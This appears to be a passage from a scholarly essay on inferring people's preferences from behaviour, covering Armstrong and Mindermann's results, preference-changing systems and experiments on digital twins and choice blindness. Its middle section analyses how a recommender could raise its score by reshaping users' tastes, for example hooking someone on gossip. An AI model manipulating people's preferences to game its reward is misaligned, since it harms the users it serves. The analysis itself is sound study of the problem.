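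The system also can't protect Maya by hedging. *Regret* is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best possible policy would have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, its regret will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function. If the worst possible regret is 100, the system can't guarantee regret below 50 without a further assumption about what Maya wants.

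Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference doesn't rule out a planner that ignores its goals. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce all of Maya's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations have programs barely longer than that minimum. One is that Maya wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she earns a point for doing whatever she in fact does at each moment, and always acts to earn it.

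Preferring simpler explanations also can't rule out one that gets all of Maya's goals backwards. If we reverse every goal in the correct explanation and replace her planner with one that pursues the opposite of the goals it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. The row in which β is −1 is a specific case of this.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single symbol. The proofs therefore apply only to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a goal, in short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones because it would have to specify how much each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant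 digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong about the length, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish Maya's goals from their opposites.

The observer can still forecast perfectly what Maya will do, as it could from the start. The difficulty comes when the system uses its forecasts to help her.

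A poker example shows how knowing what information someone acts on could reveal her goal. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing so confidently that he may have a stronger one. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. We could tell which goal she had if we could see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, but we would need to know what different processes in her brain represented. In practice we would watch how she played when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even then, interpreting her play depends on many assumptions about how people behave.

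### Further assumptions, and what people say

People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include ideas about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A system that infers preferences needs such assumptions too.

One approach is to give the system a list of known biases, but the list may leave out the one that affects Maya, since psychologists discovered many of these biases only recently. Another approach is to have the system learn her biases along with her preferences, but without some limit on what a bias can be, the reversed Maya is possible again. Both approaches depend on assumptions about her biases, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work showing that inferred rewards can be very sensitive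 to errors in the assumed model of behaviour.

The person may also still be learning. In her first year at the firm, Maya might accept every meeting because she doesn't yet know which ones matter. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone start badly and improve. They consider one learner whose average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and another who gradually comes to follow the Boltzmann model with the right goals. They prove that some inference methods have guarantees in these settings and that others cannot have any. Both settings assume that the person gets better at pursuing one fixed goal. If Maya was instead coming to care more about work, the observer would mistake a change in her goals for an improvement in her skill.

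Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume *resource rationality*, which means that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. When Maya accepts a meeting by reflex at the end of a long day, she saves herself the effort of planning, so her choice is weaker evidence of what she wants than a choice she thought about all weekend. The system looks for an explanation in which her behaviour makes sense given her limits, rather than the shortest explanation. That should count heavily against the hypothesis that Maya reliably defeats her own purposes, since it is hard to see what effort she would save by doing so. But the assumption can favour the wrong evidence, because if she spent the weekend feeling guilty, her long deliberation may reveal less about her values than the reflex did.

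If a system asks Maya whether she wants to go to dinner, her answer is formally one more piece of behaviour, and a thoroughly perverse Maya would say the opposite of what she wanted. To learn from her answer, the system has to assume that she is usually sincere and usually has some idea of her own goals. Almost everyone assumes this about other people, and the assumption is enough to make it very unlikely that she wants the opposite of what she says.

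Her statements are less helpful for working out how much of her behaviour is a mistake. If the assistant asks which of last year's forty missed dinners she should have attended, her answer may depend on how it asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their own values, and that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the kind of gamble that caught out Savage, and some change their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a person's assessment of her own rationality can't simply settle the matter, because a different history or a differently worded question might have changed it.

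That is a good objection to treating her answer as a measurement, but it is weaker if she is partly deciding what to prefer, as Savage was when he revised his choices. The mathematics cannot represent such a decision, because it assumes that her reward function existed before anyone asked her.

### Values that don't fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward function could represent what Maya values, even if we knew exactly how she reasons. Their first reason is that people's preferences can be *incomplete*, as in Chang's hard choices, where a person neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good. Sometimes the underlying values seem *incommensurable*, meaning the person has no common scale for weighing them. She might, for example, have to choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political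 freedom.

A single number for each option can't represent this, because either two numbers are equal or one is higher. Suppose Maya is torn between the job at the hospital near her family and the one at the laboratory abroad, and chooses each half the time in imagined versions of the decision. A Boltzmann system with a positive β will infer that the jobs have equal utility, and that a small rise in pay at the hospital should make her more likely to choose it. But in a hard choice, as Chang argued, a small improvement may not settle the choice. Several scores per option can represent this. Suppose the hospital scores 8 for family, 3 for research and 5 for pay, and the laboratory scores 3, 8 and 5. If one job ranks above another only when it is at least as good on every score and better on one, neither job ranks above the other. Raising the hospital's pay score to 6 improves that job but still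 doesn't rank it above the laboratory.

Defenders of single utilities reply that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Maya might swap the hospital offer for the laboratory offer because she doesn't prefer either, and then, for the same reason, swap the laboratory offer for the hospital job at a lower salary, which is worse than the offer she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley and others, answer that she can avoid this by refusing any option she ranks below one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the lower salary without having to rank the two jobs.

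Another limitation of reward functions, which is easier to fix, is that they usually score each moment separately and add up the scores. If Maya promises her mother on Monday that she will come on Friday, a function based only on Friday's circumstances can't reward her for keeping her word. A designer can add promises to the description of each day, but has to think of doing so. Scoring whole histories instead of moments avoids the problem but makes inference harder. If a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, or her utility function may assign a point to that exact sequence of purchases.

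Because people construct their preferences from reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person first *evaluates* the options by distinct values, then *commensurates* those values where she can, by deciding how to trade them off in that situation, and finally *decides*. The two Mayas with identical calendars, one of whom is paying off her brother's debts, would differ at the first step.

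Their proposals still allow developers to use reward functions for some tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they will usually trade quality against cost, and a single score works well enough. For an assistant that helps with all of a person's life, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to aim for the standards of a good assistant rather than the user's preferences. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what the user values. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without trying to decide which is best for her. It lets her values change in acceptable ways, and it may refuse to help her harm others. They point out that chatbot training already works partly like this, since companies ask raters whether an answer is helpful or truthful rather than whether it suits the raters' own lives.

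An assistant built this way still has the same difficulty inferring what Maya wants from her behaviour. The advantage is that its developers have decided it should leave the choice to her when her behaviour doesn't show what she wants. But they also have to say what counts as an acceptable change in someone's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to set such standards collectively, which raises questions about collective self-government.

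### Preferences that the system changes

A system scored on how well it satisfies people's preferences can raise its score by giving them preferences that are easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a version of this problem for general assistants. An assistant scored on its total success across all its tasks has an incentive to persuade its user to ask for easier things.

Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formally modelled preferences that change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer describes a world by its possible states, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replaced the single function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ (theta) stands for what the person currently wants. The system's actions can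 change θ, and the same event can receive different scores depending on θ.

Suppose a video feed knows Maya's tastes perfectly. It can leave them alone and show her documentaries worth 5 points a day to her, or 50 over ten days. Or it can instantly get her hooked on celebrity gossip, which is worth 8 points a day by her new tastes (80 in total) but 1 point a day by her old ones (10 in total). A designer who counts what Maya likes at the time she watches will compare 80 with 50 and have the feed change her tastes. A designer who counts what she liked at the start will compare 10 with 50 and have the feed leave them alone. Both designers know exactly what she wants and when, so more accurate inference wouldn't settle their disagreement.

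Common training methods favour one answer or the other without anyone having chosen it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises the findings of Carroll and colleagues. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people had when they demonstrated what they wanted, which here means documentaries. Training on human feedback favours the judgements people make after they have interacted with the system, by which time Maya may like gossip. A short-sighted system has less incentive to change people, but may also do less for them. If changing Maya's tastes took a day, with 1 point on that day and 8 on each of the other nine, it would still produce 73 points, but a feed that maximised only the current day's score would never start changing them.

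We can't simply forbid such changes, because the same figures could describe a good one. Suppose Maya has asked the feed to help her learn to love string quartets. Quartets are worth 1 point a day by her present tastes and 8 by the tastes she hopes to acquire. The totals are again 50, 80 and 10, but now she would probably be annoyed if the feed kept showing her documentaries. The important difference is that she asked for this change, which the totals don't record.

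Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. The rule forbids the gossip, since 10 is less than 50, but it forbids the quartets for the same reason. Doing nothing always passes. Kanwal and Tran think the rule would often recommend doing nothing in real situations.

Another idea is to make the system uncertain about which tastes count. If it assigns probability w to the new tastes and 1 − w to the old ones, changing Maya is worth 80w + 10(1 − w). This is more than 50 only if w is above about 57%, so a system with a low w would leave her alone. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out in an appendix that a system may be able to choose which new goals to give someone. Suppose it finds a harmless-looking hobby that is worth 100 points by the tastes it would create and 48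 by her old ones. Even if w is only 5%, the expected total is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 48, or 50.6. That is slightly better than leaving her alone, so the system changes her, although it assigns a 95% probability to this making her worse off.

In the same appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann try to define *overriding* someone's goals as putting her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those goals badly. There is no neutral starting point, so a system that leaves Maya as muddled as it found her also counts as overriding her goals. They conclude that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. This is a serious omission for Maya, because she might accept all the robot's judgements about her goals and still object to losing control.

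### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do so. They represent a person's preferences in layers, including short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Their model tracks how these layers and the person's beliefs change over time. It also separates what the AI does from the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames the options, because people and institutions can change the design directly. The system has to estimate the person's wellbeing, and tries to improve it within five constraints.

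The first constraint limits conflict between the layers. A system shouldn't feed Maya's desire for praise at work in a way that undermines the family she says she is working for. The second, *reflective endorsement*, requires that she not be too dissatisfied when she looks back on what happened. The third limits how far the system may move her preferences from what they would have been under some comparison policy. The system also shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

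Kanwal and Tran's version of reflective endorsement uses the preferences a person has at the end of the period. In the ten-day case, Maya likes gossip by then and looks back on ten days of it with pleasure, so the feed passes. A feed that taught her to love quartets would also pass, and a firm that taught her to despise people who go home for dinner might pass too. Reflective endorsement sounds like what philosophers such as Frankfurt and Christman were looking for, but Christman's test also requires that she not reject how she acquired the preference, which is a separate question from whether she is glad of the result.

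The method therefore relies heavily on its limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between Maya's expected preferences under the system and under the comparison policy, add up the distances over time, and set a maximum for the total. They also cap the distance at each step. These limits could stop the gossip, but a strict limit would stop the quartets as well. Adding up the distances also means that, over ten days, a lasting change on the first day counts ten times as much as the same change on the last. A system could therefore wait until just before the final assessment to make her easier to please, if the daily cap allowed it.

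Choosing what to compare against is just as difficult. It could be a world with almost no intervention, but for a student Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor, whose influence nobody would want to eliminate. If someone is already addicted, comparing her with how she would be without help may preserve the addiction. Kanwal and Tran say that these are normative choices, that their five constraints are only one possible set, and that the problem remains underdetermined without further commitments about which changes are improvements.

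They are right to make those choices visible. But their system still has to infer Maya's preferences and beliefs from her behaviour and words, so Armstrong and Mindermann's results still apply, now to several layers of preferences that change while the system is learning them. The model also doesn't represent her consent separately. If she asks for string quartets, her request can count as evidence about her preferences or as a sign that they are changing, but not as permission. A designer could add a sixth constraint requiring permission for large changes, which would distinguish the quartets from the gossip more directly than any measure of distance.

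### Thicker models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes representing people's values along with why they hold them and how the values fit together. The aim is to distinguish values from other influences on choice, such as habit, addiction and social pressure. The paper also criticises the growing practice of just writing values down as text. An AI told to "be helpful" to a student with a take-home exam might give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas, and the word "helpful" doesn't settle which. Adding another instruction after something goes wrong can have unforeseen effects.

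Their alternative, *thick models of value*, sets conditions on what counts as a value without prescribing which values people should have. One condition might be that a value is part of living well for the person, not just a means to something else. Others require that a value be connected to situations in which people have had to make moral choices, or that it remain useful across many points of view. Under a fourth, a new value may be an improvement if the person can see that it corrects an error or omission in the old one.

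The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what they would attend to in choosing a response, rather than which response they prefer. Some people who first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% said that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

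That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but participants may have found the interview fair even if it didn't discover what they already valued. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations with an AI, it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. The same could happen in these interviews. Someone who started with scripture and ended up talking about mentors may have found a deeper reason for her first answer, or she may have accepted a more moderate answer that the chatbot made easy to express.

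Thick models also face the problem of separating goals from reasoning. If all we have is Maya's behaviour, we can attribute any set of thick values to her and adjust our account of how she acts on them until it fits. The conditions on what counts as a value are further normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. They may well be better assumptions than a positive β, because they draw on more of what people know about one another. But they can be wrong about a particular person. If Maya says she values ambition, a system that excludes things valued only as means might discard her answer and look for something deeper, even though she values ambition for itself.

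Thick models do somewhat better with changing preferences. A thick model could record that Maya came to love quartets because she learned to hear things she had been missing, whereas nothing comparable explains her taste for gossip. But the Maya whose firm converted her might also say she had been missing something, namely how much she could achieve. We would need a standard for judging her reasons to tell whether she had corrected a mistake or made a new one, and theories of autonomy differ on what that standard should be.

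Smart and colleagues also want richer accounts of value, although their 2026 review doesn't offer a model. They recommend learning from anthropology, which studies what people value as part of the societies they live in. Of the papers they read, 87% used utility maximisation. They classified only 3% as describing values thickly and 53% as treating values as fixed, but pairs of annotators agreed only about half the time on either question, so the last two figures are weak evidence. The disagreement is also a warning for anyone building thick models, since even researchers who favour the idea struggled to agree on which descriptions were thick.

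Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical. It has one practical advantage even if the theory is wrong, which is that people can read and dispute a structured description of their values. Maya can't easily dispute a reward function that scores meetings at 1 and dinners at 0. If her assistant instead recorded that she takes late meetings to be someone her colleagues can rely on, she could tell it that this was true when she was new but no longer is. Her correction would be useful evidence even if the assistant could overrule it. But she would have authority over the description only if the assistant acted on her correction even when its own model predicted that she would be back in the office on Thursday night.

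## Experiments on whether inferred preferences match what people choose and endorse

Experiments are needed to find out how often a system that makes ordinary assumptions about people would be right about Maya, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs don't settle that. In most of these experiments, researchers build a digital twin of each participant, ask both the same questions, and compare the answers. In others, they show people what a system has inferred about them and record how they react. A few measure what people gain from stating their own wishes or making their own decisions.

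### What "85% as accurate" means

In the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues reported that twins built from two-hour interviews matched 68.85% of people's answers to a standard American social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The twins were therefore about 85% as accurate as the people themselves (68.85 divided by 81.25).

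Dividing by people's own consistency is fair, because no twin could match Maya's answers both times if she changed them. But a method can score high on this scale without using any information about individuals. In the 2026 version of the study, which used a newer language model, predicting that everyone would give the most common answer scored 75%. Twins given only basic facts such as age, race and politics scored 76%, and the best twins, built from both interviews and surveys, scored 92%. The 75% baseline makes a score of 85% less impressive than it sounds, but 92% is still a real achievement.

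Park and colleagues also checked whether the twins' answers reflected particular people or just the model's defaults. They compared each twin with a simulation that had no information about anyone. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with this generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, so their answers did reflect information about individuals. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten. In other cases the model had to infer it, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

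Interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in the economic games, and none of these twins came closer to people's choices than the average choice in each game did. The twins with the most self-reported information were also slightly worse than the demographic ones at predicting who would be generous. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture people's self-understanding and the values they express, but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is involved. What Maya says differs from what her calendar shows in the same way, and a twin built from a long conversation with her might reproduce only what she says.

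### The same twins on new questions

A larger public dataset produced one of the most favourable results for digital twins and one of the least favourable. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and habits of thought. According to *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset, twins built from these answers matched people's responses to held-back questions 87% as often as people matched their own responses when asked again.

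Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, measuring 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers registered the outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick flattering ones afterwards. Accuracy here means how close a twin's answer is to the person's, with 1 as a perfect match.

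| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The extra answers made almost no difference to accuracy, and the gap between the top two rows could easily be due to chance. They improved correlation more, though it was still low at 0.20. Peng and colleagues calculated correlation across people for each question, so it measures how well the twins reflect differences between people, such as Maya being keener than her brother to share an article. A good guess about the average person does not help with this.

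Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how twins can score well on accuracy and badly on correlation. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it, since someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. In each of four public datasets, predicting the average for everyone beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The model's predictions accounted for only about 2% to 11% of the variation in people's deviations.

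Fickleness explains only part of this. In one of the datasets, people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like the taste for jazz, rather than a general habit of answering high or low. The model, inferring from hundreds of other things people had said, recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

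Better use of the same records would help somewhat. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to them that accounted for 15% of the variation, compared with 5% for the language model, though the statistical model had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question. Training language models on human answers made their predictions worse. In one case, the predictions became almost as varied as real people's answers but matched each person's own answers less closely. A company that checked only whether its simulated customers looked realistic as a group would have counted this as an improvement.

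*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also reports, from tests of personality twins, that models with low average error often stay close to a general expectation of how people score, though GPT-4 is a partial exception.

These results may seem to contradict those of Park and colleagues, whose best twins clearly beat the most common answer. The difference may be partly due to the newer model, and partly because their survey asked about attitudes, many of which people had already touched on in interviews and related questions. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single dataset. The model recovered a fair amount of what was particular to each person on ten questions about policies people supported, but almost nothing on 29 other questions, even though people's answers to those were nearly as stable.

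Twins therefore seem to predict best when a question resembles something the person has already told them. Maya's assistant should guess well whether she will accept another Tuesday meeting. It has much less relevant information when her father falls ill, when a wrong guess would matter most. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cautions that tests on existing datasets can't show how twins would handle truly new questions. Its estimates of the savings from twins also leave out the cost of collecting such detailed profiles.

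### Talking like someone and judging like them

Some companies want AI twins to meet people on their owners' behalf, so that two users of a dating service need to meet only if their twins get on. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested this with recordings of video calls between strangers, who rated afterwards how much they liked each other. They built twins of 710 people from each person's other calls, had the twins hold their own versions of 355 pairs' first conversations, and compared the results with the people's ratings.

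A language model that read the simulated conversations predicted how much the real pair had liked each other almost as well as when it read the real conversations, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.32. But the twins were poor judges of whether their owners liked someone. Given the real conversation, they could tell which of the two people had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. They also rated partners about 4.4 out of 7, while people gave 6. When the researchers told a twin its owner's average past rating, its scores moved to about the right level, but it mostly copied that number and gave too little weight to the conversation.

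Ye and colleagues also tried to make the twins talk more like their owners. This didn't improve predictions in the test they had planned in advance, and in a later exploratory round it made them clearly worse, partly because the altered twins kept repeating whole sentences. A better imitation might have avoided this repetition. A twin that sounds like Maya could easily persuade her brother that it knows what she thinks, but this experiment gives him no reason to believe that it does.

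### Choosing between whole lives

Economists want to know how people trade income against health or a longer life, but real choices rarely isolate these tradeoffs. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before publishing any of the human results, so the model couldn't have learned the findings in training.

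Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about two thirds of the time, more often than another person did. People who saw a pair again four weeks later repeated their own choice 74% of the time.

The model could have this advantage without knowing anyone personally, because its choices were less erratic than people's and tended to follow the majority. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, once random variation is set aside, about 80% of people prefer one life in a typical pair and 20% prefer the other, and that the model picks the majority's choice in 86% to 92% of pairs. If Maya is in the 20% on some pair, a model that picks the majority's choice will be wrong about her. Telling the model a person's age, sex and family situation, and even their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to work, money and risk, made no meaningful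 difference. The researchers say they can't establish the preferences of specific individuals.

The model's trade-offs were less reliable than its choices. When it answered immediately, the dollar values it implied for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices slightly better, but its implied dollar values were off by 50% to 150%. The order of the stories also affected its immediate answers about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. An economist who wants a rough average could accept such errors, but they are another reason not to substitute the model's answers for Maya's.

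### Recognising oneself in a portrait

A model can make correct predictions about a person from a description that the person would reject. To find out how people respond to such descriptions, Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people to chat over several weeks with a bot called Day. Day's instructions were to act as a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, on subjects from rodeos to burnout. They also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire about values such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their chats.

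The predictions were exactly right 30% of the time and within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. Random guesses would fall within one point 44% of the time if every answer were equally likely, so the predictions were better than chance, but not by a great deal. Participants also rated how much several AI characters sounded like them, without knowing what each was based on. Characters built from their own chats scored 77 out of 100, characters with random values scored 51, and characters designed to be their opposites scored 35.

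Next, participants saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire chart and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised she had misread several questions. Another, who is Korean, said that people from her country tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she might have been more opinionated if she had retaken the questionnaire. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, though only seven agreed that it can have values.

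The 13 were giving an opinion about AI in general, which is different from approving everything in their own portraits. The researchers also recruited a small, young sample, with an average age of 23, through their own networks. No comparison group saw somebody else's portrait, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of reading a detailed, fluent account of oneself.

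One participant rated his country's security and stability as five out of six in importance. The model predicted two, because he had never brought the subject up. After reading its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues think the fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer. His agreement doesn't show whether the prediction was right. Like most people, he may have cared about security all along without mentioning it to a chatbot, or he may have given the respectable answer on the questionnaire and then noticed that it wasn't true.

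In another case the model seems to have helped. It gave nature a low score for a participant who had said nature mattered a lot to her. She thought the gap was fair, distinguishing between how much she cared about nature and how little she was doing about it. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, add that some participants revised their view of themselves on the spot, and that several noticed this happening.

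Recognising a portrait is weaker than endorsing it, because a person can accept that it fits without approving of the motive it describes. Maya can see herself in "puts work first" while wishing it weren't so. Recognition can also come from the portrait's own influence. If she reads a persuasive account of her ambition and begins to think of herself as ambitious, the account becomes more accurate because she read it, and her agreement can't confirm that it was accurate before. Endorsement is open to the same influence. A careful test would record participants' values before they saw any portrait and again some weeks later, and would show some of them a portrait of someone else.

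### Which inferences people accept

People can also object to an inference that is true. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that searches a person's ChatGPT history for things the person never stated but a model could infer. For example, a request for help with a sick-leave email might suggest that the writer has an ongoing illness or feels under pressure at work. Eighteen regular users judged 215 such inferences about themselves.

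Participants were more often curious than upset about the inferences, although most found at least one uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted. Others were correct, but the person wanted them hidden or thought the system didn't need them. Some people wanted errors corrected or removed, and others were happy for accurate inferences to exist as long as they could limit who used them. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot company using them.

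A more accurate system would correct the distorted pictures, but it would not resolve objections to correct inferences, which are about who has the authority to use them. Someone may accept that ChatGPT has correctly guessed her illness and still deny that an advertiser has any right to act on the guess. The findings come from people willing to share their chat histories for a study, who may well be more relaxed about such inferences than most people.

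In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether personalised help makes people feel that the result is more their own. They asked 46 people to read two opposing articles and then write an argumentative essay. For 24 of them, an AI assistant based its suggestions only on passages they had highlighted. For the other 22, it used the full articles.

The result was the opposite. People in the personalised group highlighted more and read for longer, but they then edited less and reported less autonomy, less ownership of the essay and less credit for it. Qin and colleagues conclude that people had come to highlight in order to give the AI material rather than to understand the articles. Feeling that an essay is one's own isn't the same as having a purpose of one's own, and the two groups' assistants worked from different amounts of text, which may explain part of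 the difference. But the experiment undermines the assumption that people will feel they own something because a system made it from their choices. If Maya's assistant drafted a letter to her mother from phrases in her old messages, she might still feel that she hadn't written it, even if every phrase was hers.

### Defending choices one didn't make

Experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden suggest that asking people what they want and why, the obvious alternative if inference has these limits, is less reliable than it looks.

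In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson and Hall showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In a few trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. In the other cases, many fluently explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

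Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the trick with moral opinions, which matter more to people than strangers' faces, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a paper survey that secretly reversed some of the statements after people had rated them. For example, a participant who had agreed that governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic might now appear to have agreed that they should not. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

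In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people who accepted altered answers about political issues still leaned towards them a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also explained the altered answers in their own words.

This is the strongest evidence that describing a person can change them, because the researchers knew the description was false. Suppose Maya's assistant tells her that she has always preferred the laboratory job and asks her why. She may give good reasons, believe them, and still prefer the laboratory a week later. The assistant shouldn't count her reasons as confirmation, because they show only that its suggestion worked. An assistant should therefore ask people what they prefer before showing them its guess.

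But choice blindness also weakens the case for relying on what people say about themselves. Participants explained switched choices in much the same way as real ones. If people can sincerely give invented reasons for choices they didn't make, they may also invent some of their reasons for choices they did make. Maya sincerely says she works late so that her colleagues can rely on her, but this could be her real motive or a plausible story she put together when the assistant asked.

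The experiments don't show that self-report is worthless. Many participants noticed the switches, and the method deceives people when they have little reason to be suspicious. Most people would notice a switch in something as important to them as their spouse or job. A more generous reading of the results is that people partly make up their minds by giving reasons, as Moran would expect. A woman who argues for limits on surveillance may come to believe in them because of her arguments. But someone else still chose which side she argued for, and an assistant that did this to Maya would be steering her deliberation without her knowledge.

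### What people say when someone asks

Asking people what they want still produces information that their choices leave out. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value came up in more than a quarter of the answers. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

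A rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers can't express any of this, or say that she wants one kind of behaviour by default and another on request, a distinction many respondents drew. But the respondents' answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what first came to mind more than what people would think after reflection. The two people who sorted these answers into categories agreed only moderately, which suggests that the wording was quite open to interpretation.

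Asking people what they want can also change a system's goal. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), by Poruz Khambatta and colleagues, compared the effects of two recommenders in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people. One was designed to match what people actually wanted at the moment, and the other to match what they said they would ideally want.

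People clicked somewhat less on recommendations based on their ideals, but they felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. They also said they were more likely to use it again and were more inclined to believe the company had their interests at heart. Judging the two systems by clicks alone would therefore have favored the one users liked less.

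This result suits Maya, whose wish to choose differently would have scored badly in Ellis and Huang's test. Khambatta and colleagues instead asked whether people were glad of what they got, and found that people's stated ideals were useful for predicting this. These ideals were ordinary statements of how people would like to choose, not the idealised preferences of philosophers, and the system only had to work out which recommendations fitted them.

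The trial was brief, however, and participants reported the benefits themselves. Someone who has just said she ideally wants serious reading may be pleased to receive it without reading much of it. Choice blindness raises another doubt, because people may also make up an ideal when asked for one. A year-long follow-up would show whether participants still endorsed their stated ideals and whether they had come any closer to them.

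### What people will give up to decide

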